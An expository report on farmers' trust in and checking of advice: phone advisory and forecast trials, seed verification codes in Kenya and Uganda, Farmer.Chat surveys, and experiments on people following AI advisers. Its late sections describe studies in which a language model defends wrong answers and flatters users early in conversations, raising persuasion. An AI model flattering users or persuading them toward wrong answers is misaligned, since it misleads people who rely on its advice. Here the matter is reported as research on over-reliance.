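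By the end of the trial, nearly 90 percent of farmers with access to the service had called in and 40 percent had asked a question. On average, they had spent about seven hours on the service, mostly listening to the weekly messages.

The farmers' trust in phone advice rose from near zero to above 6 on a scale of 10. Those offered a training session used the service for about an hour more than the others, but the session rarely changed the other results. Regular phone contact seems to have been enough to build trust, although the trial doesn't show how much the number of calls mattered.

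The service also became an important source of advice. When researchers asked farmers for their most important source for each kind of decision, those with access were 29 percentage points more likely to name phone advice for weather, 17 points for pests and 9 points for fertiliser. They were no more likely to name it for crop prices, which the service didn't cover. This suggests that farmers weren't just praising the service to please the interviewers.

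After a year, farmers with access relied less on dealers for advice about cotton pesticides and less on their own experience for some fertiliser decisions. By the end, though, they were consulting dealers slightly more about cotton fertiliser.

Cole and Fernando found no systematic gain in yields or profit. They estimated that annual profit rose by about 1,900 rupees, from a starting average of about 136,000, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 6.5 percent. For cotton yields, the interval runs from about −3.5 to +4.4 percent. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Farmers with access also spent about 8 percent more on seed, fertiliser and other inputs.

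So trust rose sharply without any clear improvement in harvests. The weather forecasts in the weekly messages may explain this. Farmers could see within days whether the forecasts were right, and the trust they gained may have led them to believe the pesticide advice too, which was harder to judge. Cole and Fernando didn't test this, but AI users do carry beliefs from one kind of task to another.

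Farmers who came to rely less on dealers and their own experience may have given up two ways of checking advice. A farmer who remembers that a pesticide failed last year can question a recommendation to use it, but one who relies on the phone service instead has nothing to compare the recommendation with.

For cotton pesticides, it seems more likely that farmers replaced a worse source with a better one. The audit found dealers recommending products that no longer worked, whereas the service's answers came from agronomists who earned no commission. Farmers also moved away from dealers on the subject where the audit had found the dealers' advice poor. For decisions that farmers had based on their own experience, there is no similar evidence that experience was the worse guide. It may have been, since farmers can draw the wrong lesson from a few noisy harvests.

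The survey can't show whether farmers checked advice less, because they named only their most important source. Suppose a farmer used to ask the dealer and act on the answer, but now hears the phone message and then asks the dealer whether it is right. The survey would record a switch from the dealer to the phone, even though the farmer had started to check. It would record the same switch for a farmer who now follows the phone message without asking anyone.

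Before the trial, farmers could answer about 14 of 44 basic farming questions, and access to the service raised their score by less than half a question. They probably didn't learn enough to judge the advice much better.

### Coffee farmers and false alarms

Unlike these trials, *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) followed farmers after an adviser's mistake. It studied coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka, first in games and then with a real forecast service.

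The games involved 1,212 farmers. In one game, they saw rainfall forecasts for two villages and advised a trader where to set up a stall. A tea seller, for example, would sell more in the rain, so a village with a 90 percent chance of rain was a better choice than one with 60 percent. Farmers staked between one and five points on their choice. A random draw based on the forecast probability then decided the weather, and they won or lost their stake.

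Farmers picked the better village 87.5 percent of the time after a round in which the forecast weather had arrived. After a round in which it hadn't, they did so about three percentage points less often, and their average stake of 4.2 points fell by 0.2 to 0.3.

Those forecasts were sound. In the game, a village with a 90 percent chance of rain stayed dry one time in ten, so one dry day was no reason to doubt the next forecast. Farmers seem to have treated bad luck as evidence of a bad forecast, much as they might blame good fertiliser for a poor harvest. They could also have staked less because losing points made them more cautious generally, but caution doesn't so easily explain why they chose the worse village more often.

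The real service began in April 2024 and reached more than 27,000 farmers. Precision Development, a non-profit that employs two of the three researchers, ran it with the Coffee Board of India. Every five days, farmers received a recorded call forecasting rainfall for the next five days. Some farmers heard only the expected amount of rain, while others also heard how likely it was.

Surendra and colleagues recorded whether farmers answered each call and whether the previous forecast had been correct. They counted a forecast as a false alarm if it gave rain at least a 50 percent chance and none fell. Farmers answered 61 percent of calls after a correct forecast and about 51 percent after a false alarm, a relative fall of 15 percent.

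Researchers usually can't easily tell whether an error caused a change like this, because people who get more wrong answers may also ask harder questions or use the adviser more often, and either habit could affect whether they stay. Forecast errors avoid most of this problem. If ten forecasts each give a 70 percent chance of rain, about three will fail, and which three does not depend on the farmers. The researchers could therefore treat the failures as a natural experiment, since it was a matter of chance which farmers got a wrong forecast and when.

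Even if chance determines which farmers get a false alarm, those farmers also go five days without rain. They might answer fewer calls in dry weather because they are working outside or thinking less about rain. Surendra and colleagues adjusted for the calendar week, the rain that had fallen and current conditions, so dry weather alone probably doesn't explain the result. Confusion about percentages doesn't explain it either, because farmers who heard only an expected amount of rain reacted in much the same way.

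The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers compared each farmer's calls with the same farmer's other calls, the drop after a false alarm was 4.5 percentage points, or about 7 percent. The larger estimate may include differences between farmers that the other adjustments missed. But the smaller one may understate lasting effects, because an early error that makes a farmer permanently less likely to answer also lowers the average used for comparison.

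In the same comparison, the share of calls that farmers answered was also 3.4 percentage points lower after rain that the service had not forecast. This estimate rests on fewer cases, because most calls came during the monsoon, when the service usually predicted rain.

### A lucky start

Farmers reacted less strongly to a false alarm if the service's first forecasts had been correct. A later false alarm reduced the share of calls they answered by 8.3 percentage points if their first five forecasts had all been correct, and by 12.9 points if any of the five had been wrong. Early accuracy also seems to have increased farmers' trust in the service. In a phone survey of about 500 users some months later, those whose first five forecasts were all correct were 17 percentage points more likely to report high trust.

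Surendra and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1. After the *t*th forecast, a farmer's new trust is (1 − γ) times the old trust, plus γ if the forecast was right. The weight γ equals θ/*t*, so each new forecast moves trust less than the one before. The chance of answering the next call rises with trust along an S-shaped curve.

In the researchers' illustration, trust starts at 0.5, θ is 0.2 and the farmer has an even chance of answering the first call. If the first forecast is wrong, trust falls to 0.4 and the chance of answering falls to 27 percent. If it is right, trust rises to 0.6 and the chance rises to 73 percent. If the next four forecasts are right in both cases and the sixth is wrong, the sixth lowers the chance of answering from 60 to 56 percent for the farmer whose first forecast was wrong, but only from 87 to 85 percent for the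 other farmer, who has heard one fewer error.

A few correct forecasts at the start are weak evidence that a service is good. A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time gets the first five right 59 percent of the time, and one who is right 70 percent of the time does so 17 percent of the time. Five correct forecasts are therefore only 3.5 times as likely to come from the better forecaster as from the worse one. In Karnataka, all the farmers' forecasts came from the same system, so farmers who had a lucky start had little reason to expect better forecasts later than farmers who had an unlucky one.

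Tolerating errors helps farmers if the service stays good, because they keep hearing useful forecasts. If the service got worse, the same tolerance could keep them relying on it for longer. The trial didn't test this.

Although there were many farmers, the evidence for the effect of early accuracy is also limited because farmers in the same area received the same forecasts, and the service covered only 21 areas. Even with different joining dates, farmers received at most a few dozen different initial sequences of forecasts. A false alarm in the first forecast also had only a small lasting effect, reducing the share of later calls that farmers answered by 1 to 1.5 percentage points overall.

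Other differences between farmers also affected their reaction:

| Farmers compared | Smaller fall after a false alarm, in percentage points | Larger fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in the area | More variable: 6.2 | Less variable: 11.1 |
| Main difference in crop | Didn't grow arabica coffee: 7.2 | Grew arabica, which is more sensitive to weather: 12.5 |
| Irrigation | Had working irrigation: 8.6 | Had none: 10.2 |
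| Attitude to risk | Less averse to risk: 9.4 | More averse to risk: 12.4 |

Farmers with more to lose from bad weather generally reacted more strongly. Farmers in areas with variable rainfall were an exception, perhaps because they needed forecasts more or were more used to surprises. Under the rule that weighs the effort of checking against the expected loss, farmers with more to lose also had the most reason to check forecasts against another source. They may have done so, but the records cover only phone calls, which they answered less often.

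### Leaving a service or checking it

After a visible error, farmers used the service less, but this doesn't mean they checked it more. A farmer who ignores the call doesn't hear the forecast, so can't check it against one on television.

Farmers who skip calls miss good forecasts as well as bad ones. If they kept answering and compared each forecast with another source, they could catch some of the bad ones without losing all the good ones.

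Many of these farmers could easily have made that comparison. Before the service began, 91 percent of those who played the games got forecasts from another source, although only about a third trusted them. Two forecasts may share mistakes, but comparing them takes only a minute or two.

In the phone survey, farmers were 14.5 percentage points less likely after a false alarm to say that they had relied on this service's forecasts for a decision in the past month. But their reliance on forecasts of any kind didn't change significantly. Some may have switched to another, possibly less accurate, source. Others may have started to compare sources, which the survey didn't measure.

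A farmer who misses a call may still hear the forecast. Farmers could phone a number to hear the latest one, and 79 percent of surveyed users said they shared forecasts with others. People can also use a service less for reasons other than a loss of trust. In Gujarat, use of the phone service peaked at sowing and harvest and declined after the first six months. Cole and Fernando suggest that farmers had by then learned much of what they needed.

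The other trials also measured reliance or learning, not checking. BenYishay and Mobarak tested farmers' knowledge and inspected their fields. Maertens, Michelson and Nourani asked about plans, and Dar and colleagues counted the farmers who grew the seed and listened to what dealers recommended. None of them recorded whether a farmer had read a label, asked a second source or tried the advice on a small patch first. Because the advice was meant to be good, farmers who tested it carefully would usually have ended up doing the same thing as those who followed it blindly.

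A forecast service could come closer to measuring how often farmers check its forecasts by asking them, just after an error and again after a correct forecast, whether they had consulted another source before irrigating or spreading fertiliser. It would have to include farmers who no longer answer its calls, or it would miss those who have given up on it.

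## Do farmers check seed when they are given a quick way to do it?

Kenya's seed market shows more directly than the trials in Malawi and India whether farmers check. Since 2018, every packet of certified seed has had to carry a code that farmers can check by text message. When researchers taught farmers to use the code and the other signs of quality on a packet, the share who said they had been able to check their seed doubled, but most trained farmers still didn't report checking.

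### A code on every packet

The Kenya Plant Health Inspectorate Service tests each batch of seed after manufacture and certifies it only if more than 90 percent of the sampled seeds germinate. After certification, it has little capacity to track the packets. Agents and small shops may store them badly, sell them after they expire or buy seed from unauthorised suppliers.

To check a packet, a farmer scratches a sticker to reveal a code and texts it in. The reply gives the packet's registered details, such as the packaging date, which the farmer can compare with those on the packet. If someone has already used the code, the reply includes a warning, because a counterfeiter may have copied the code from a genuine packet.

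This is checking in the strict sense, since the reply doesn't come from the dealer. But it tests the packet, not the dealer's recommendation, and a genuine packet may hold a variety that doesn't suit the farm. The farmer also has to buy the packet before scratching the sticker, so a bad reply comes too late to stop the purchase, though it can still stop the farmer from planting the seed. The farmer can see the expiry date, the lot number and any holes in the packet in the shop, before paying.

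Seed packets often fail a check. Hsu and Wambugu (2024), in *Can informed buyers improve goods quality?*, report that 42 percent of the packets their secret shoppers sampled lacked at least one of these quality markers, usually a valid expiry date. In markets they first visited in 2021, 97 percent of packets had a valid sticker but only 64 percent had a valid expiry date, according to an earlier version of the paper (Hsu and Wambugu 2023).

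The date was also a better guide to seed quality than the sticker. In laboratory tests, seed from packets with a valid date germinated about 6 percentage points better than the rest, while a valid sticker made no clear difference. If farmers judge by five remembered packets, as in Roth and colleagues' model, and faults fall at random, all five will have valid stickers 84 percent of the time but valid dates only about 10 percent of the time. Farmers who check only whether the code is genuine will therefore probably conclude that the text message is a waste of effort, while those who read the dates will keep finding old seed.

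### The Kenyan trial

Just before the main planting season of 2020, Hsu and Wambugu's team taught farmers the quality markers at village meetings and door to door. They had picked 136 areas by lottery for training and kept 146 for comparison. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Consumer information to reduce counterfeit agricultural goods in Kenya*, describes these as 282 market areas, and the paper, which is the source of the figures here, counts 302 markets in them. In 2021, secret shoppers also visited 104 other areas where no one had been surveyed or trained. Seed and sellers there looked much the same as in the comparison areas, so the first survey probably hadn't made sellers more cautious.

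Five to six months after the training, interviewers phoned farmers who had planted hybrid maize and asked whether they had been able to verify the quality of their seed, and how.

| What farmers told the interviewers | Comparison farmers | Effect of training, in percentage points | Effect if the household head hadn't finished primary school | Effect if the head had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had been able to check their seed | 18% | +19 | +8 | +28 |
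| Named the text-message code as a way to check | 29% | +24 | +12 | +34 |
| Named the expiry date as a way to check | 15% | +5 | None detected | +10 |

These are farmers' own reports, and some trained farmers may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Their purchases, also self-reported, changed too. Over two seasons, 31 percent of comparison farmers bought hybrid seed in the local market. Trained farmers were 5 percentage points less likely to buy it there and 7 points more likely to buy it elsewhere. The trainers had said nothing about where to shop, so some farmers were probably rejecting what local sellers offered.

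Trained farmers also reported harvesting 55 kilograms (6.5 percent) more maize per acre, with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 13 percent. The gains were concentrated in remote areas, where the markers predicted germination better, and were somewhat larger among educated households.

Checking alone can't easily explain a gain of 6.5 percent. If training led 19 farmers in 100 to check, and 42 percent of their packets would otherwise have had a fault, about eight farmers in 100 avoided a faulty packet. Each of those eight would have had to harvest about 80 percent more to raise the average by 6.5 percent. Hsu and Wambugu cite Bold and colleagues' estimate that even replacing local seed with the best hybrid seed raises yields by only 28 to 38 percent. So the true gain may be near the bottom of the range, or the training may have helped farmers who didn't report checking.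 The second explanation has some support, because 44 percent of trained farmers said the information had affected which seed they bought or where. For example, a farmer who goes to a bigger shop may get fresher seed without looking at the date.

### Not knowing how and choosing not to

Seventy-one percent of comparison farmers didn't name the code as a way to check seed. The regulator had not yet run a major campaign about it, and the sticker hardly explained its purpose. For most of these farmers, not knowing how to check is enough to explain why they didn't.

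Training raised the share of farmers who named the code by 24 points and the share who checked by 19, so most farmers who learned about the code seem to have used it. The gap between more and less educated farmers was about as wide for naming the code as for checking. This suggests that less educated farmers checked less mainly because they retained less of the training, not because they were less willing.

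About 53 percent of trained farmers named the code, but only 37 percent said they had been able to check their seed, so at least 16 percent knew of the code but either didn't try to check or tried and failed. Some may have decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Others may have left the shopping to a relative or failed to find a date hidden inside a lot number. Researchers could separate these groups by having every farmer complete one check and then seeing who repeats it without help.

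### Uganda's labels

Uganda had introduced similar labels a few years earlier. Farmers could text the code on a label to confirm what the product was. *An evaluation of the impact of e-verification on counterfeit agricultural inputs* (Ashour, Billings and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem the labels were meant to solve: farmers who fear counterfeits buy less, which lowers the price of genuine products and can drive them off the market.

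Gilligan, Karachiwalla and Thai (2019) report the final results in *An Evaluation of the Impact of E-verification on Counterfeit Agricultural Inputs*. They matched 240 villages in pairs and ran a campaign in one village of each pair, with recorded phone messages and meetings where staff demonstrated the labels. Half of the campaign villages also got discount vouchers. About two thirds of households in the campaign villages had heard of the main label, compared with 2 percent in the other villages.

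Yet very few farmers tried a code. For maize seed, fewer than 1 percent did with the campaign alone and 2 percent did with the discount. For herbicide, the shares were 10 percent and 15 percent, and staff often helped farmers check when they redeemed their vouchers.

These figures are low partly because few farmers had a label to scratch. Hardly anyone bought labelled maize seed, and only about 20 percent of households in the campaign villages bought labelled herbicide. If these percentages are shares of all households, about half of the herbicide buyers in villages without the discount tried the code.

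The contrast with Kenya is also smaller than it looks, because Kenyan farmers could count a glance at the expiry date as a check. In the earlier version of their paper, Hsu and Wambugu also report a narrower measure, the share of households that successfully used the text-message code. Over two seasons, 7 percent of comparison households did so, and training raised that share by 9 percentage points.

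In Uganda, farmers bought more even though few checked. Gilligan and colleagues estimate that knowing about the labels raised the share of households using hybrid maize seed by 5.4 points, from 10.5 percent, and the share using the herbicide glyphosate by 7.7 points, from 44 percent. Knowing about the labels also made farmers less likely to believe that half or more of the labelled maize seed was fake. The labels seem to have reassured many people who never scratched one. Relying on labels without checking them may be reasonable if counterfeiters avoid products that anyone could check. The campaign may also have encouraged buying in general, because use of fertiliser, which wasn't part of the main labelling scheme, rose by about 5 points.

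Scratching more labels also wouldn't have told farmers whether a product was any good, because the labels confirmed only its identity and nobody tested its quality. If a shop had let genuine seed spoil, the text message would still have confirmed that it was genuine. Barriga and Fiala (2018), in *Are inputs really so bad?*, found that Ugandan maize seed was generally pure and of high physical quality, a more favourable result than Bold and colleagues'. UConn Today's *Why Storage and Handling are to Blame for Uganda's Poor Quality Seed* argues that policy has concentrated on certification and labels while neglecting transport and storage.

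Seed companies largely abandoned the labels on maize. In *Postmortem on Recent Experiments with E-verification in Uganda's Seed Sector*, Blair, Gralla and Goentzel (2022) report that the labels survived on vegetable seed, which is almost all imported, and on some farm chemicals. In 2018 they interviewed seed companies, input dealers, industry representatives and staff of the American aid agency USAID, but they didn't survey farmers. Their review is therefore better evidence of the industry's difficulties than of why farmers didn't scratch the labels to reveal the codes. AGRA's *Uganda SeedSAT QCSP Recommendations 2022* (2023) still listed as an open question whether such labels were needed alongside the existing ones.

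### Later seasons

Neither trial clearly shows whether farmers kept checking. In Kenya, the 19-point effect comes from a single season. The earlier version of the paper reports an 8-point effect on being able to check, but it averages two seasons and includes households that bought no hybrid seed. About 59 percent of comparison households bought hybrid seed in an average season. If the effect on hybrid users had stayed at 19 points, the average over all households should have been about 11 points, or about 9 if the effect had vanished in the second season.

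The estimate of 8 fits fading slightly better, but its margin of error includes 11. The two versions may also have counted answers differently, because the same arithmetic predicts that 11 percent of comparison households would report checking, but the earlier version gives 14 percent.

The number of sellers is only indirect evidence of whether farmers kept checking seed. It hardly changed in the first season after the training, but was lower 7 and 13 months after the training. Some sellers may have left because farmers were still checking, or because they had lost customers in the first season.

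The effects of information did fade in another Kenyan experiment, on maize sold as food. IFPRI's *Information and food quality in informal markets* (2026) reports that information about quality reduced sales of poor maize, but that the effects had weakened about two months later as new maize reached the markets. This was a change in sales, and it may have had little to do with people losing the habit of checking. None of these studies followed farmers who already checked regularly to see whether a run of good seed packets made them stop.

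### Farmers who leave checking to others

A farmer who never checks might still get better seed if other customers' checks force the dealer to improve. Hsu and Wambugu model a village with one seller to show when this should happen. Customers who check refuse bad packets, so the seller loses more sales as more people check, and eventually has to stock better seed or stop selling seed.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a seller earns 100 shillings on each bad packet, has 50 customers who buy one packet each, and needs 3,000 shillings a season to keep selling seed. If 40 percent of customers check and leave, the remaining 30 bring in exactly 3,000, so the seller can't keep selling bad packets if any more start checking. If good packets cost the seller 20 shillings more each, switching to them is more profitable once more than 20 percent of customers check, and everyone gets better seed.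 But if good packets cost 60 shillings more, selling them to all 50 customers would earn only 2,000, so the seller quits instead. Farmers who don't check then lose their local shop without getting better seed.

In Kenya the outcome looked more like the second case. The training reduced the number of seed sellers per market by about one in six, although this estimate is only just distinguishable from no change. Secret shoppers got no better seed in the training areas. The share of packets with every quality marker was 1 percentage point higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and germination was no better. Prices didn't change detectably either.

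Too few customers may have checked their seed to give sellers a reason to stock better seed. The team's flyers reached about 20 percent of local seed customers, and its trainers spoke face to face with about 9 percent. But markets with two or three days of training showed little sign of responding differently from markets with one. Sellers may also have been able to tell which customers checked. Hsu and Wambugu point out in the earlier version of the paper that such sellers could keep their good packets for informed buyers. The secret shoppers asked for popular or cheap seed, so sellers would probably have assumed they didn't check.

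Checks could protect other people more directly if farmers shared what they found. In half of the training areas, the team also explained how to report bad seed to the authorities, but only two farmers later said they had reported any. Sharing ratings may work better. Africa Live's *What changed when Ugandan farmers rated input quality and local vendor services* describes a pilot in Uganda's Busoga region in which dealers' ratings rose over time and the dealers sold more maize seed. Ratings reach farmers who never check seed themselves, but they can also spread mistakes. For example, a farmer who blames the seed for a poor harvest caused by dry weather may give an honest dealer a low rating.

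## Do people notice when an AI adviser is often wrong?

A chatbot's answer has no expiry date or scratch-off code to help a farmer judge it. Researchers have begun to test whether people still notice when an AI adviser is unreliable, mostly with American students and online volunteers. Participants came to follow a bad adviser less if they learned the right answer after each piece of advice. Without that feedback, they followed an adviser that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right.

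### Chatbots for farmers

Farmer.Chat, made by the non-profit Digital Green, answers farmers' questions about crops and livestock, which they can type, speak or send as photos. *Farmer.Chat* (2024) reports more than 15,000 users in four countries. The service now has more than a million users, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*. It was one of five pilot services in a programme that the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

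To explain how the pilots work, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Kenyan farmer who phones to ask in Swahili when to plant beans. Software turns her speech into text and translates it into English. The system classifies the question as weather-dependent and fetches a forecast. A language model then looks up planting advice in a library of farm documents and writes an answer, which the software translates into Swahili and reads aloud. The whole process takes five to eight seconds.

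A mistake could enter at any of these steps. The software might mishear the crop, the forecast might be wrong, or the library might be out of date. The farmer hears only the finished answer, so she can't tell whether any of this has happened.

### Surveys of trust and satisfaction

The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed 800 farmers who used the pilots in early 2025, according to BMZ Digital's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. The main result was a satisfaction score of 60, the percentage of farmers very likely to recommend the service minus the percentage unlikely to. Comparable digital services scored 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But satisfied users may still be getting bad advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

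Farmers who don't follow advice aren't necessarily doubting it. Half of those who hadn't applied the pilots' advice said they lacked the money or couldn't get the inputs.

60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a later survey of 450 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya, measured reliance more carefully. Interviewers reminded farmers of their recent questions and asked what they had done. The interviewers hadn't seen the chatbot's answers, so they couldn't prompt farmers to repeat them. Analysts then compared each farmer's account with the recorded answer. *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, also by 60 Decibels, reports that 66 percent of farmers said they had acted on an answer, and that 80 percent of those described something that at least partly matched it. About half of all the farmers had therefore followed the advice to some degree, and 99 percent called it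 trustworthy.

The published highlights of these surveys don't include how often farmers checked an answer before acting on it. One farmer said he could confirm the chatbot's recommendations with an agrovet, a shop that sells farm inputs, before applying them. Another said he no longer went around asking people for advice. If both then followed the chatbot's advice, the surveys would count them the same way.

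Many users also trusted other sources, most commonly friends, family and community members (45 percent), but also extension workers (33 percent) and dealers (25 percent). But 79 percent of users had passed on Farmer.Chat's advice in the previous month, so a neighbour who agrees with the chatbot may have heard its answer from someone else.

The 99 percent figure comes from people who had chosen to use the app, more than half of whom had a university or polytechnic education. Nganga, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Farmer Information Ecosystems in Kenya*, asked 120 farmers in focus groups to assess AI-generated advice. The farmers found the advice fairly clear but had little trust in it, and many preferred extension officers or local radio. Surveys of users can also miss people who have stopped using a service. According to Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting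 agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, only about 27 percent of registered users of digital farm services in Kenya use them repeatedly and see a benefit. The Farmer.Chat survey reduced this problem by including anyone who had used the app at least once since January.

A randomised trial of Farmer.Chat is under way in 600 villages in Kenya's Nakuru county. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes the plan to install the app on farmers' phones in half of the villages and follow them until March 2027. The main outcomes are farmers' use of extension services, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Whether farmers check the app's advice is not listed among these outcomes, but the results may show whether farmers with the app consult extension agents less, which would leave them with one less way to check it. An April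 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry added sessions in 100 villages where users compare their experiences with the app. The researchers have not yet posted results.

Developers' own tests won't show how often farmers notice wrong advice. Kpodo (2026) writes in *Beyond the model* that most of these tests concentrate on technical scores such as accuracy and often ignore trust and usability. An accuracy score measures only how many answers are wrong.

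### Five conversations with an adviser

The most direct evidence on whether people notice a bad AI adviser comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they judged whether a billiard ball or an Earth of the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

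The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be right.

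The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never learned it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser always defended a wrong answer.

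| Fifth question | Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Followed it, with feedback | Followed it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the student was confidently right about | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students followed the adviser with the better record more often when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference without it. The gap between 48 and 38 percent is small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the always-wrong adviser was more persuasive.

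The 67 percent figure is the most relevant to advisers that are usually right. These students had seen the adviser get four answers out of four right, and they then gave up a correct answer, in which their average confidence had been about 95 percent, to follow its wrong one. An adviser that is right 90 percent of the time will get its first four answers right about two times in three, so many of its users would also see four right answers before their first wrong one. Without feedback, only 38 percent of students gave up their correct answer, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance with about 50 students in each group. Feedback therefore helped protect students from a bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow a good adviser's first mistake.

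Those students weren't necessarily being careless. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong about two of them. Students who got feedback and had the always-right adviser learned that it had been right both times it disagreed with them. When it disagreed again, its record gave them good reason to follow it. They could have avoided the mistake by working through the question again or, if the rules had allowed it, by looking it up.

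It may even be reasonable to follow an adviser after four mistakes in a row. Suppose a student expects the adviser to be right nine times in ten, as if they had already seen it get nine out of ten answers right. After four wrong answers, that record becomes nine right out of 14, or 64 percent. In the first experiment, students' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question was 21 percent, on a scale where zero means a pure guess. With two choices, that is roughly a 60 percent chance of being right, so the adviser would still look slightly more reliable than the student's own answer.

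### Doubts that people don't act on

Students without feedback noticed some errors. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted 83 percent of the always-right adviser's answers but only 53 percent of the always-wrong one's. Afterwards, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes. Yet doubting particular answers didn't make them less likely to follow the always-wrong adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

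In the first three experiments, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than other students. Those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Across all four experiments, AI advisers that flattered people early in a conversation persuaded them more often, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

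Some older experiments found that people can learn how good an adviser is without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite one from 2000 by Yaniv and Kleinberger, in which advisers guessed the years of historical events. A guess that was centuries off could reveal a bad adviser. In another, from 2021, Pescetelli and Yeung found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. This helps people identify good advisers if they are usually right themselves, because a good adviser will then agree with them more often than a bad one. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by making every participant get half of the first four questions wrong.

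A simple calculation shows how informative the clue is. Suppose a user is right on two-choice questions with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

| How often the user is right | Agreement if the adviser is always right | Right 95% of the time | Right 90% of the time | Always wrong |
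|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 32% | 34% | 70% |

A knowledgeable user would soon notice an adviser that is always wrong. But they would struggle to tell an adviser that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 95 percent, even though the first makes twice as many mistakes. A user who is wrong more often than right would think a bad adviser was better than a good one.

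Farmers seem to judge chatbots partly by whether the advice agrees with what they already believe. Rural 21 reports that, in early tests of Farmer.Chat, trust rose significantly when the advice matched farmers' own experience and what other advisers had told them. Agreement is a useful test if their experience is sound, but harvests are noisy, so farmers can draw the wrong conclusions from them. If a chatbot correctly told Tanzanian farmers that their local fertiliser was good, they might trust it less because they believed otherwise.

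### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues expected people to distrust the AI at first and rely on it more as it proved reliable. The fourth experiment tested this with 263 participants recruited online from the general American population. All received feedback. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and right half the time for others.

When an AI adviser disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83 percent switched to its answer. After the adviser had given four right answers, 90 percent switched, which isn't a statistically clear increase. After it had given two right answers and two wrong ones, 55 percent switched.

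That comparison may hide some growth in trust. The AI defended the right answer more often in the first conversation than in the fifth, and right answers are easier to defend. Among conversations in which it was right equally often, the share of people who switched rose from 74 percent in the first to 90 percent in the fifth. A different adjustment gave a weaker result. So a good record may increase reliance somewhat, but most of the reliance was there from the start.

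The hypothesis that usually reliable advice makes people check less assumes that they check at first. If most people accept an AI's answer the first time they talk to it, a long run of right answers can't reduce their checking much. However, many participants had probably used chatbots before the experiment, so they may already have received months of right answers.

Earlier researchers more often worried that people would rely too little on algorithms. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a human. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Jones and colleagues' results fit both findings, since their participants relied heavily on the AI at first and less after seeing it fail.

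### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment also compared AI advisers with human ones. Across all five conversations, participants ended up giving the AI adviser's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 percent of participants followed the AI and 50 percent followed the human.

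The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those with an AI guessed correctly. The result may have had more to do with the quality of the arguments than with faith in machines. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59 percent of conversations, compared with 13 percent for the humans. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

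The third experiment also suggests that the AI's arguments mattered. Students who got only a one-line hint from the AI, with no explanation, followed it 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students who had a conversation with it.

The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to defend an answer they had rejected. An extension agent who has inspected the field should do better. The Kenyan farmers in the focus groups preferred extension officers, and in *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 Ghanaian farmers said they trusted AI advice more when they knew an officer had verified it. But farmers who say they trust officers more might still follow a chatbot after hearing its arguments. Researchers could test this by giving farmers the same advice from an agent and a chatbot and seeing which they act on.

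People also seemed to learn more from the AI's record than from the humans'. In the fifth conversation, they followed an AI that had always been right more often than one that had been right half the time (90 versus 55 percent). For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly.

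### Learning when an AI is wrong

To rely on an adviser selectively, people have to learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether they can. They had 200 people watch an animation of coloured dots and showed them an AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right, then saw whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right on half of the trials.

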